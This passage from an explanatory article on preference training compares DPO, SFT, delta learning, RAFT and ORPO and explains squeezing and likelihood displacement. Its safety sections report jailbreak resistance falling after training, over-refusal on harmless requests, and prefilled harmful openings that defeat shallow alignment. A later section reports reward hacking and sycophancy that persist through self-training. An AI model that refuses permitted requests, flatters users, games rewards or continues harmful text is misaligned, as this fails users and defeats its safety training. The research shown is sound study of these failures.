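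Pan and colleagues also ran SFT on the same best responses that served as the chosen ones in DPO, though they do not emphasise the comparison. With UltraFeedback, DPO against the worst responses beat SFT on all five tests, including by 5.1 points on TruthfulQA and 3.3 on IFEval. With Open Assistant, it beat SFT on four of the five. The rejected responses therefore seem to have helped, even if their exact quality made a modest difference. The model's own mistakes may be particularly useful. When Pan and colleagues mixed in 10% of rejected responses sampled from the model itself, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.5 to 39.4, although TruthfulQA fell by about two points. With poor chosen responses, the same change added only 1.9 points on AlpacaEval 2.

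### Learning from two weak responses

Geng and colleagues define delta learning by two conditions. First, the chosen response is no better than what the model can already write, so SFT on it does not help. Second, preference training on the pair still leads the model to write better responses than the chosen one.

Their clearest demonstration uses the number of bold section headings in an answer as a stand-in for quality. Before training, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct averaged 5.9 headings per answer.

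| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with nine headings | 24.6 |
| SFT on answers with three headings | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with two headings | 2.9 |
| DPO, three headings preferred to two | 81.1 |
| DPO, two headings preferred to three | 1.1 |
| DPO, three headings against three | 6.1 |

No answer in the DPO data had more than three headings, yet the trained model turned almost every word into one. Neither answer in the pair could have taught this on its own. The model learned a direction from the difference between them, and went much too far in it. (SFT on nine headings overshot as well, so DPO is not the only method that can do this.)

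For a more realistic test, they removed from UltraFeedback all responses from models about as strong as Llama 3.2 3B or stronger, then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the rest. Before this training, the model averaged 63.9 on eight tests of ability. SFT on the chosen responses lowered the average to 56.1, while DPO on the same responses paired with the rejected ones raised it slightly, to 64.5.

In another experiment, Llama 3.1 8B learned to prefer its own answers to those of the 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Its average score rose to 64.3, and reversing the labels lowered it to 63.2. Because the chosen responses were the model's own, they could not have shown it anything it was unable to do.

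The larger experiment used the same starting model as Pan and colleagues' study. The usual training data for Tülu 3 came from a pool of strong models, and GPT-4o ranked the responses at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues instead used two small models, Qwen 2.5 3B to write every chosen response and Qwen 2.5 1.5B to write every rejected one, without checking which response was better.

| Training for Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Average over 11 tests | Average of the model that wrote the chosen responses |
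| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 57.2 | – |
| DPO, Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 45.8 |
| DPO, Llama 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 55.5 |
| DPO, Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 57.5 |
| DPO, original Tülu 3 data | 63.0 | – |

The cheap pairs performed as well as the expensive ones. Relabelling the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs with GPT-4o did not help either, giving a score of 62.9. GPT-4o's labels matched the rule of preferring the larger model's response in 80.5% of cases, so about a fifth of the rule's labels were wrong by GPT-4o's standard. Useful differences included the larger model getting a problem right when the smaller one did not, giving more detail, and showing its reasoning where the smaller one gave only an answer.

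To explain why this can work, Geng and colleagues study a much simpler learner, one that sorts points into two classes by drawing a boundary through the middle of the data. A stronger teacher supplies the preferred labels and a weaker teacher the rejected ones. Let α measure how closely a boundary's direction matches the correct one, with 1 for a perfect match, and write α₀ for the student, α_c for the stronger teacher and α_r for the weaker one. Training improves the student if

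(α_c − α_r) × (1 − α₀²) > α₀ × s

where s measures how far the difference between the teachers points in the direction of the student's existing errors. The left side is positive whenever the first teacher is better than the second, even if both are worse than the student. When the data have many dimensions, two unrelated sets of errors rarely point the same way, so s is usually small. For a student that is right 80% of the time and teachers that are right 70% and 60% of the time, at least 90% of possible teacher pairs help once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

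The proof assumes that the teachers' errors are unrelated to the student's, but real language models learn from much of the same text and may share many errors. The 1 − α₀² term in the condition also shrinks as the student improves, so weak teachers should help less when the student is already very good.

### How both results can be true

Pan and colleagues' formula does not rule out delta learning. Their argument that a model cannot do much better than its chosen responses uses the special case where β is 1, but developers commonly set β between 0.03 and 0.1. At 0.1, the formula raises the ratio to the tenth power.

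Suppose the reference model writes the rejected responses to the mould question, and the chosen responses are only slightly better on the whole.

| | Good answers | Mediocre answers | Poor answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model and rejected responses | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Chosen responses | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Best distribution with β = 1 | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Best distribution with β = 0.1 | 99.4% | 0.6% | under 0.01% |

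In this example, good answers are twice as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones. Raising this ratio to the tenth power gives 1,024, so the model that minimises the loss would almost always write good answers, even though four out of five chosen responses are mediocre or poor. Training usually stops long before this optimum, so actual gains are smaller. Still, the example shows how a model can do better than the average chosen response without seeing any new kind of answer.

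In the heading experiment, the trained model even wrote answers unlike any in its data. This seems to conflict with another of Pan and colleagues' theorems, which says that a step of DPO leaves the probability of a high-quality response unchanged if that response cannot appear in the data at either end of a pair. The theorem assumes that training can adjust each response's probability separately. In a language model, all responses depend on the same weights, so an update that favours three headings over two also affects answers with ten or eighty. The theorem is a reasonable warning that DPO doesn't directly push the model towards good answers missing from the data, but it doesn't show that such answers cannot become more likely.

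The experimental results also differ less than the conclusions drawn from them. In Pan and colleagues' runs with UltraFeedback, even pairs whose chosen response came from the second-worst tier raised AlpacaEval 2 from 12.7 to 25.8 and improved every other test except MMLU. Geng and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen response matters up to a point. Chosen responses from Qwen 1.5B, which was much weaker than the model in training, gave a gain of 2.1 points, compared with 6.2 for those from Qwen 3B. Once the chosen responses were about as good as the model's own, making them better added little to the average over 11 tests. SFT, by contrast, helped only when the responses came from a stronger model, and SFT on answers from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen gained less than DPO with answers from the 3-billion-parameter one.

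A developer could therefore start with chosen responses about as good as the model's own and make sure the rejected ones are clearly worse. Paying for higher-quality chosen responses makes the most sense when the goal is better writing in chat, where Pan and colleagues saw the largest gains.

### How wide the gap should be

Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets, one for every pair of the seven Qwen 2.5 models, with the larger model writing the chosen response. GPT-4o graded samples of the responses from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average gap between chosen and rejected scores grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Only the two datasets that paired the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- and 14-billion-parameter models left the model being trained worse than it was at the start. Both responses in those pairs were much better than what the model could write, and both became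 less probable during training. They suspect that the model was learning to avoid good behaviour.

A very wide gap can also do harm. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) scored responses from 0 to 9 and formed pairs with different gaps. Pairs 2 or 3 points apart gave the best results, on average 1.3 points better than pairs 1 point apart and 5.4 points better than pairs at least 4 apart. They think pairs with small gaps are noisy and pairs with large gaps are too easy. The score of the chosen response mattered even more. With the mix of gaps held constant, pairs whose chosen response scored at least 8 beat pairs whose chosen response scored 6 or less by 9.35 points, which supports Pan and colleagues.

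The two studies' numbers cannot be compared directly. Geng and colleagues' 0.55 is an average over a dataset in which individual gaps vary widely, while He and colleagues sorted individual pairs by gap. Sorting also changes which prompts remain, since a gap of 4 or more can occur only where some response was quite bad.

*Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) measures the gap relative to the spread of rewards for responses to the same prompt. It compares 21 datasets whose chosen and rejected responses come from different parts of the reward distribution, and finds that the rejected response should be about two standard deviations below the mean. If rewards for a prompt's responses average 5 with a standard deviation of 1, the rejected one should score about 3. This may explain why choosing the worst response works well in some experiments and badly in others. If rewards follow a bell curve, the worst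 of 5 samples is on average about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, but the worst of 200 is about 2.7 below. A developer with a few samples should use the worst as the rejected response, but one with hundreds should probably ignore the very worst.

*Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) gives a theoretical argument for using pairs with a large gap between the two responses, where the model already gives the better response more probability. But its theorem is about how quickly training reduces the DPO loss, and a pair that is easy to learn can reduce the loss quickly without teaching the model much.

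A single quality score also doesn't show how the two solutions in a pair differ. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, trained four versions of an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on pairs of mathematical solutions by a smaller model, one for each combination of right and wrong final answers. The model started at about 71.1% on mathematics, and the four versions ended between 71.9% and 73.0%. Training the model to prefer a right answer to a wrong one helped most, but even the reverse helped slightly.

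Lee and colleagues infer that the model learns more from the quality of the reasoning than from the result. When they selected pairs by how much better the steps followed from each other in the chosen solution than in the rejected one, 5,000 pairs did about as well as the full 16,500. But if reversed labels also help, part of the gain may come from DPO training itself rather than either end of the pair. On science questions, the two versions with wrong answers as the rejected examples did best by about half a point, which weakly suggests that the rejected end carries some of the signal.

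### Weaker models as a source of rejected responses

Delta learning offers a simple way to get bad outputs, which is to use a smaller model from the same family. The smaller model makes ordinary mistakes without being prompted to, so the developer does not need a helpful-only model or instructions to behave badly.

The Allen Institute for AI used this method for its open model Olmo 3. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that further SFT on reasoning written by Qwen3 32B made the team's model worse. The team then used the same kind of reasoning as the chosen responses in 200,000 preference pairs, with rejected responses from Qwen3 0.6B. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo model improved from 66.2 to 70.7 on a 2025 mathematics competition and from 75.8 to 81.9 on a programming test, but lost about three points on each of two tests of following precise instructions.

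This supports the claim that responses can still be useful in preference pairs when they no longer work as targets. It doesn't test the bolder claim about weak chosen responses, since Qwen3 32B outscored the Olmo model on most tests. For a second version of Olmo 3, which answers without long reasoning, the team added pairs ranked by a language model and found that the two kinds of data complemented each other.

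Other developers have had mixed results.

- *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes DPO on Olmo 3's pairs that at first left a model less accurate than before. The same recipe had not harmed a model with a conventional architecture. The developers suspected a mechanism that spreads work among the model's specialised parts, and switched it off for this stage.
- In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026), pairs from one family of search models, with 7 billion parameters over 3 billion, lowered a stronger model's score on multi-step questions by 1.3 points. The chosen responses were right more often than the rejected ones, so a real gap in accuracy was not enough.
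- Lee and colleagues had more success with reasoning. Pairs from two weak models, of 7 and 3 billion parameters, worked about as well as pairs from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 whose answers had been checked.

The most serious challenge comes from *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026). They kept the prompts from an existing dataset, whose responses came from many models and had been ranked by a judge, and replaced those responses with ones from a single pair of models, one larger and one smaller. A one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model gained 4.8 points on average from the original dataset but lost 0.14 points with single-pair data, averaged over several pairs. Six other models also did worse with a single pair than with the original data.

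Their explanation is the authorship problem again, and they calculate how large it can be. Let p_c and p_r be how often the models that write the chosen and rejected responses show some habit, such as using bold type. Someone who looks only at that habit, and guesses when it gives no clue, picks the chosen response with probability

½ + ½ × |p_c − p_r|

If the larger model uses bold type in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, a rule that picks the answer with bold type, and guesses when both or neither has it, will pick the larger model's answer 75% of the time. More data from the same two models would not change this. Curci and colleagues found that simple formatting features separated chosen from rejected answers to mathematics questions almost perfectly for one pair of models and fairly well for another.

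They could not remove these clues directly, so they drew responses from nine models and ranked the models roughly by ability, without using a judge. Compared with the average single pair, this helped three of the four models they trained and made almost no difference to the fourth. One model's gain rose from 0.8 to 2.0 points. The results were still well below those for the judged data, so variety among authors explains at most part of the problem.

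It is not clear why Geng and colleagues saw no such disadvantage, even with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. Their best pair of generators wrote answers of similar length, while in Curci and colleagues' Qwen and Gemma pairs the chosen response was longer more than 80% of the time. But Curci and colleagues' OLMo 2 pairs had no such difference in length and still did badly. A developer who wants to use a single pair of models should at least test it against a mixed pool first.

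He and colleagues found a more severe case of the same failure. When outside models wrote every chosen response and the model being trained wrote every rejected one, its average score on three tests fell from 16.9 before training to 15.9. Reversing the two sources gave 23.4, and letting either source supply chosen or rejected responses gave 29.4. Pan and colleagues' online DPO also paired outside responses against the model's own, but did no such damage. This may be because their model kept writing new rejected responses as it changed, so training did not keep pushing it further from its old ones.

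### What carries over to safety

Most of these tests measure ability. Pan and colleagues' closest measure to safety was TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Geng and colleagues did test safety, using six benchmarks on which higher scores are better.

| Model | Refusing unsafe requests | Resisting jailbreaks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT | 96.2 | 90.1 |
| After DPO, Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 96.1 | 89.2 |
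| After DPO, Llama 3B over 1B | 96.5 | 82.0 |
| After DPO, Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 96.3 | 74.7 |
| After DPO, original Tülu 3 data | 95.6 | 79.1 |

The pair that improved ability the most also reduced jailbreak resistance the most. Geng and colleagues point out that Qwen 3B is easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B, scoring 57.6 against 71.1, so the larger model's responses were better for mathematics but worse for safety. Their explanation does not fit the Llama pair, because Llama 3B resists jailbreaks better than Llama 1B, yet training on that pair still lowered jailbreak resistance by eight points. They also suspect that the prompts, which all these datasets share, rarely produced useful differences in safety. Olmo 3's pairs included about 12,000 safety prompts, or 6% of the total, and the model's safety score rose by 0.5 points at 32 billion parameters and 1.9 at 7 billion.

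A developer can't assume, then, that a generally better model gives safer answers. If the aim is safety, someone has to check that the chosen response is the safer one, even if it came from a larger model.

The tendency to overshoot probably carries over. Suppose 30% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones decline a harmless request, and the model declines it 5% of the time before training. With β at 0.1, a model that fully minimised the DPO loss would decline it 92% of the time. Real training would stop well short of that, but a small, unintended difference in caution between the chosen and rejected responses could still make a model much too cautious, just as one extra heading produced 81.

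Pan and colleagues' advice to improve the chosen responses also needs care. In *More is Less*, models were less resistant to jailbreaks when the chosen responses came from GPT-4o than when they were the best of the models' own attempts. Graded responses from a single model, like those of Mu and colleagues, avoid this problem because the source of a response reveals nothing about its label.

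## Does training on good outputs make bad ones less likely?

Training on good outputs doesn't necessarily make bad ones less likely. When a good answer gains probability, other outputs must lose it, but those may be harmless text rather than bad answers. So even if the chosen responses produce most of the benefit of preference training, a developer who drops the rejected ones can't assume that bad outputs will become rarer.

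### Good and bad answers can rise together

The good and harmful answers to the mould question are both short cleaning instructions in English, and both mention the window and scrubbing. A base model trained on the good answer learns to give cleaning instructions instead of continuing with another question, which can make the harmful answer more likely too. The invented figures below show how this might happen when SFT uses only good answers. Each cell gives the natural logarithm of a probability, with the probability in brackets.

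| Kind of output | Before SFT | Early in SFT | Late in SFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good answers | −4.6 (1%) | −1.2 (30%) | −0.1 (90%) |
| Bad answers | −3.9 (2%) | −2.3 (10%) | −3.2 (4%) |
| Text that doesn't answer the question | −0.03 (97%) | −0.5 (60%) | −2.8 (6%) |

The base model rarely gave advice of any kind, so bad advice was rare at the start. Early in training, bad answers are five times as likely as they were at the start, although good answers have overtaken them. Late in training, bad answers are still twice as likely as they were at the start.

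Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small base model, on only the chosen responses from an Anthropic preference dataset. The log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses rose together, and some rejected responses became more probable than the chosen ones.

The SFT loss contains no penalty for the rejected response. It still pushes against alternatives to the training response, because raising one token's probability takes probability from the other tokens that could have filled the same position. But because the model's weights are shared, the same update can push some of those alternatives up by more than this effect pushes them down.

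Their remedy adds a penalty to the SFT loss:

ORPO loss = SFT loss − λ × log σ( log[ odds(y_w) / odds(y_l) ] )

Here y_w is the chosen response, y_l is the rejected one, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The odds are P / (1 − P), where P is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. With λ at 0.25, the 2.7-billion-parameter model Phi-2 won 71.8% of comparisons with DaVinci003, versus 48.4% after SFT alone. However, the baselines may have been poorly tuned. After SFT in the same study, Llama 2 7B produced outputs that the researchers could not evaluate, and adding DPO did not fix this.

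### The rise may not last

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, followed more kinds of response through several passes over the training data. They begin with a formula for how one training step on a prompt and its target changes the model's prediction for some other text:

change in log-probability ≈ −η × A × K × G

G is the gap between the model's current prediction and the target, and η is the step size. K measures how strongly the two texts depend on the same weights, and A converts changes in the model's raw scores into changes in log-probability. Training on one text barely affects the other when K is close to zero, but tends to raise the other's probability too when K is large.

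Researchers fine-tuned Pythia and Qwen 1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 chosen responses and checked the probabilities of other responses every 25 updates.

| Response to the same prompt | Probability during SFT |
| --- | --- |
| The chosen response | Rises throughout |
| The rejected response | Rises slightly, then falls |
| A rephrased version of the chosen response | Rises slightly, then falls |
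| The words of the chosen response in random order | Falls throughout |
| The chosen response to a different training prompt | Rises throughout, but more slowly |

Ren and Sutherland attribute the turn in the second and third rows to G shrinking. As the model gets better at predicting the chosen responses, training on them raises the probability of similar text less, and the downward pressure from probabilities having to sum to 1 becomes the larger effect. Hong and colleagues may have measured only the early rise. A developer who stops after one pass through the data could also stop during that rise.

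The last row describes a problem that more training does not fix. If the data include a good answer about removing limescale with vinegar, SFT may also make that answer more likely in reply to the mould question. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is how SFT encourages some hallucinations, in which a model answers one question with facts or phrases from the answer to another.

Neither study shows that SFT makes dangerous answers more common. Both averaged over many rejected responses, which Ren and Sutherland note are often reasonably good. They also found that their models treated all text written by ChatGPT as similar, regardless of content. SFT might therefore raise the probability of a bad answer more if its style matches the training data.

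### Rewarding only correct answers

A model that already answers questions can train on its own good outputs. One method, RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning), has the model write several answers to each problem, discards the wrong ones and uses SFT to train the model on the rest. It then repeats the process with the updated model.

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, compared RAFT with reinforcement learning methods that also use the wrong answers. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 1,024 mathematics problems. GRPO, one of the reinforcement learning methods, weights each answer by

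(reward − average reward) / standard deviation of rewards

where the average and standard deviation cover the four answers to the same problem. If one answer is right, with a reward of 1, and three are wrong, with rewards of −1, the right answer gets a weight of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. RAFT would train on the right answer and ignore the others. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics tests.

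| Training | Trains on wrong answers? | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | No | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ (RAFT with limits on each update) | No | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Reinforce (basic reinforcement learning) | Yes | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |

Training on good outputs with RAFT++ reduced Qwen's share of wrong answers from about 76% to 44%, without directly training against any of them. This probably worked because most of the model's outputs were already attempts at the problem, so much of the probability that correct attempts gained had to come from incorrect ones.

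RAFT++ also improved faster than GRPO at first. It slowed down after about 100 rounds, and GRPO eventually overtook it. Xiong and colleagues trace the slowdown to a loss of variety, which they measure by entropy:

entropy = −Σ p × log p

where the sum runs over the model's options. Four equally likely options have an entropy of 1.39. If one option has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, the entropy is only 0.17. It fell much faster under RAFT++ than under GRPO. Training on correct samples makes whichever solution the model happened to find more likely to appear in the next round, until the model rarely tries anything else. If its favourite approach fails on a problem, it then has little chance of finding one that works.

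There are ways to preserve variety besides negative examples. RAFT++ limits how much one update can change a token's probability. When Xiong and colleagues loosened the limit on increases but not the one on decreases, Llama's entropy stayed higher and RAFT++ performed better late in training. They also found that wrong answers can do harm, since the biggest improvement to Reinforce came from dropping every problem where all the model's answers were wrong.

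Discarding wrong answers also biases the training data towards easy problems. If the model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, four attempts at each yield on average 3.6 correct answers to the easier one and 0.4 to the harder one. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) attributes this bias to sampling every problem equally often.

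### What refusals alone teach

Safety data made up only of harmful requests and good refusals can also teach a model to refuse harmless requests. Suppose a model learns to begin its reply to "How do I kill my neighbour's dog?" with "I can't". By Ren and Sutherland's formula, "I can't" may also become more likely after "How do I kill the mould in my shower?", because the prompts are similar. The data has no examples of harmless requests being answered to offset this effect. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the same formula to the first token of a reply to study needless refusals, and proposes a remedy based on contrast.

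Dineen and colleagues measured a 19% rate of needless refusals in Llama 3.1 8B, which suggests that the effect can be large. But Meta trained that model on much more than refusals, so the figure doesn't isolate their effect.

Refusals can also teach a model how to begin a safe reply without teaching it to avoid harmful content later on. The probability of a harmful response h to a prompt x is

π(h | x) = π(first token of h | x) × π(rest of h | x, first token of h)

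Suppose the first factor is 0.5 and the second is 0.8, so the harmful response has a probability of 0.4. Training could reduce the first factor to 0.001 and leave the second unchanged. The response would then have a probability of 0.0008, but if the model wrote its first token, it would still finish the response 80% of the time.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found this pattern in Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. They compared the base and safety-trained versions' predictions along the text of harmful answers, and found that these differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that. When the base models' replies had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", harmful responses fell from 69% to 2% for Llama and from 85% to 1% for Gemma. Safety training could therefore make a model much safer by changing only the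 opening of its replies.

Both models have this weakness even though their developers also used reinforcement learning, which lowers the probability of bad samples. Qi and colleagues point out that if a model almost always opens with a refusal, it rarely writes a harmful opening for reinforcement learning to penalise. Negative examples sampled from the model would also include few harmful openings.

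### Recovering from a bad opening

Qi and colleagues' remedy is to train the model to stop partway through a harmful answer. In the mould example, the model would receive the question and the words "Mix bleach with vinegar", and learn to continue with a warning that the mixture gives off a toxic gas. The full loss is

loss = −α × E[ log π(refusal | request, first k tokens of a harmful answer) ] − (1 − α) × E[ log π(ordinary answer | ordinary request) ]

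The harmful tokens are only context, so training never raises their probability as a target. The researchers used 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. The number of harmful tokens before the refusal, k, was 0 half of the time, which gives an ordinary refusal example, and a random number from 1 to 100 otherwise. They set α to 0.2. The ordinary answers came from the original model and were included to keep its behaviour on harmless requests unchanged.

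They applied this training to Llama 2's chat version. The original model continued with harmful content in 57% of tests when its reply already contained the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer, compared with 4.5% for the retrained model. On two other kinds of attack, the success rate fell from 37% to 18% and from 55% to 11%. Helpfulness barely changed. The retrained model won 49.5% of comparisons with DaVinci003, down from 51.8%. Because the main comparison is with the original model, some of the improvement may come from the additional refusals rather than the harmful openings.

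Later work extends this idea. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) reports that a method called targeted completion reduced harmful responses from 96.1% to 16.4% in one test. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that models should learn to recover at any point in a response, because harmful text can also follow a safe opening.

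Recovery training is partly consistent with the view that models need bad outputs in training. Every target is good, but the developer still has to collect harmful answers to place before the targets.

### When a model learns from its own habits

RAFT uses a program to check each answer. Without such a check, a model that trains on its own outputs may reinforce its faults. Africa and Mani (2026) tested this at the UK AI Security Institute in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. Consistency training rewards a model for agreeing with itself, for example by fine-tuning it on whichever of three sampled answers it is most confident in.

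They first fine-tuned seven open models, of 7 to 70 billion parameters, to misbehave in one of four ways. They then trained each model on its own responses to new prompts, in more than 600 runs. Five of the seven methods they tested select, filter or refine the model's outputs and then apply SFT, without using rejected responses. As a control, they trained some models on their single most likely response to each prompt. The first two columns of figures show the average change in misbehaviour, in percentage points, for models of up to 20 billion parameters. The last column covers all seven methods and all model sizes.

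| Behaviour | Most likely response, no selection | Selected, filtered or refined responses | Share of runs in which it fell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward hacking | −7.1 | −9.1 | 63% |
| Emergent misalignment | −0.8 | −1.8 | 72% |
| Reliance on a misleading pattern | +1.2 | −0.3 | 50% |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with users' mistakes) | −0.7 | +4.2 | 25% |

Africa and Mani suggest that self-training weakens unstable behaviors and strengthens stable ones. The reward-hacking responses varied a lot, while the sycophantic ones followed a fixed template of agreement and praise. They also suspect that the increase in sycophancy comes from selecting responses, since sycophancy hardly changed on average in control runs without selection. But it fell in only 30% of those runs, so the evidence is mixed.

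The remaining two methods train a model to respond to a leading prompt as it would to a neutral one. They reduced reward hacking by about 50 points but left the models scoring close to chance on a test of general knowledge. Reward hacking may have fallen partly because the models could no longer do much at all.

Earlier training made a big difference. Sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and fell by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version. Model size may matter too. In the 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking rose in all ten runs, by 23 points on average. However, the researchers ran each combination of model and method only once.

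Training only on good outputs made bad ones more likely in an experiment by Africa and Mani. To make the models sycophantic, they used about 20 examples in which a user gave the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers and the assistant confirmed it. The models then confirmed wrong answers too, because the data contained no examples of a user making a mistake.

### The case for wider and better examples

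Those who favour good data can reply that these datasets were too narrow. Examples of the assistant politely correcting a user's arithmetic are also good outputs, and including them would discourage the model from always agreeing. Helpful answers to harmless questions that sound dangerous would likewise discourage needless refusals.

In Anthropic's experiments, training on good transcripts that gave ethical reasons reduced misbehaviour far more than training on good transcripts without them. Reasons may help because they tie a response to its situation. Unlike a bare "I can't help with that", which fits almost any request, a refusal that explains why poisoning a dog is cruel makes no sense as a reply to a question about mould.

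This reply is convincing for faults that a developer already knows about. To write good examples that correct a fault, someone first has to notice that the model agrees with wrong answers, refuses to discuss mould or carries on after a harmful opening. The developer therefore still has to look for bad outputs, even if they never enter the training data.

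## Where the probability goes when bad outputs are pushed down

The most direct way to use a bad output in training is to lower its probability. That probability then has to go to other outputs, and the loss does little to determine which ones. Some of it may go to outputs worse than the rejected one.

### The squeezing effect

Suppose a model can give only three answers to the mould question. It gives the harmful bleach-and-vinegar answer 70% of the time, a good answer 20% of the time, and the false claim that mould dies off by itself 10% of the time. The false claim is the only rejected answer in the training data. Suppose also that training directly adjusts each answer's score, and that an answer's probability is proportional to e^score.

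One unit step against the rejected answer lowers its score by 1 − 0.10 = 0.90. It raises every other score by that answer's own probability, which is 0.70 for the harmful answer and 0.20 for the good one. Before rescaling, the three values are

0.70 × e^0.70 = 1.41, 0.20 × e^0.20 = 0.24, 0.10 × e^−0.90 = 0.04

and dividing by their total, 1.69, gives the second row of the table. The other rows use the same method.

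| | Harmful | Good | Rejected claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| One step against the rejected claim | 83% | 14% | 2% |
| A second such step | 92% | 8% | 0.4% |
| One step against the claim and towards the good answer | 55% | 42% | 3% |
| One step towards the good answer only | 39% | 50% | 10% |
| One step against the harmful answer only | 59% | 28% | 13% |

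When the first step pushes down the rejected claim, the good answer's probability also falls, from 20% to 14%, because its score rises much less than the harmful answer's. In the second step, the good answer loses another six points, even though the rejected claim has only 2% left to lose.

Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove for a simple classifier that the rejected output always loses probability and that the most likely of the other outputs always gains it. Less likely outputs tend to lose probability too, especially if the probability was already concentrated on one output or if the rejected output was already unlikely.

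DPO also raises the probability of the chosen response, so the good answer gains in the fourth row. But the rejected example makes the result worse, leaving the harmful answer at 55%, compared with 39% when training only raises the good answer. In the earlier three-answer example, a negative gradient helped because the rejected answer was the most likely one, as in the last row of this table.

Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in real language models by tracking many kinds of response during DPO. Almost all of them became less likely, including rephrased versions of the chosen response. The probability had moved to the model's most likely token at each position. Over eight passes through the data, the total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63, faster than the log-probability of the chosen responses had risen during SFT.

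A model's most probable tokens do not necessarily make a good answer. Ren and Sutherland suggest that squeezing may explain why some models repeat phrases after preference training, and *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) makes the same connection. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) describes squeezing in models that also process images and attributes it to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already separates well from the chosen ones but that still produce a large, noisy push.

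Developers have a reason to use on-policy pairs, whose responses come from the model being trained. That model would often rarely write a rejected response taken from a person or another model, so making the response even less likely mostly lowers the probability of alternatives to the model's top response.

Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to run SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO. This makes the rejected responses more likely, so DPO has more probability to remove from them. Before DPO, the model trained this way won 47% of comparisons against one trained with ordinary SFT, with ChatGPT as the judge. After both models had four passes of DPO, it won 69%, or 60% with Claude as the judge.

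In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) tried the remedy on the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. The average log-probability of the chosen responses fell about as much as under ordinary DPO (12.2 versus 11.9), while that of unrelated responses fell somewhat less (20.3 versus 27.6). The remedy may therefore improve a model's answers without protecting the chosen responses.

### Likelihood displacement

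*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) studies likelihood displacement, in which chosen responses become less likely even as the preference loss improves. This is harmless if the probability moves to equally good responses, such as "yes" in place of "Yes", but the paper calls it catastrophic if the probability moves to much worse ones.

In their simplest experiments, they trained a model with DPO on a single prompt, which asked whether it agreed with a statement. Each response was one token. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" became much more likely. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the words that became more likely included "No" and "Never".

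In the three-answer example, a DPO step raised the good answer because each answer had a separate score. In a language model, a token's score is the dot product of a vector representing the context and a vector representing the token. DPO moves the context vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. This raises the score of every token whose vector points in that direction.

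An invented example with two-number vectors shows how "Yes" can gain probability. The first number stands for agreement and the second for another feature, such as mildness. "No" is (−2, 1) and "Never" is (−3, 0). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (1, 1), so each token's score changes by the sum of its two numbers.

| Token | Vector | Change in score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "No" (chosen) | (−2, 1) | −1 |
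| "Never" (rejected) | (−3, 0) | −3 |
| "Yes" | (2, 1) | +3 |

"No" has gained on "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" has gained on both. The two responses share most of their meaning, and subtracting one from the other cancels the disagreement that they have in common. (Training also changes the tokens' own vectors, which this example leaves out.)

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity called the CHES score:

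CHES = H_w · H_l − H_w · H_w

H_w is the sum of the model's internal vectors over the positions of the chosen response, H_l is the same sum for the rejected one, and the dot denotes the dot product, which combines two vectors into a single number. A higher score means that the model's representations of the two responses are more similar. The researchers sorted the pairs in UltraFeedback by this score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs. The higher the scores in a group, the more the probability of the chosen responses fell, while in groups with low scores it rose.

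### Training a model to refuse, and getting fewer refusals

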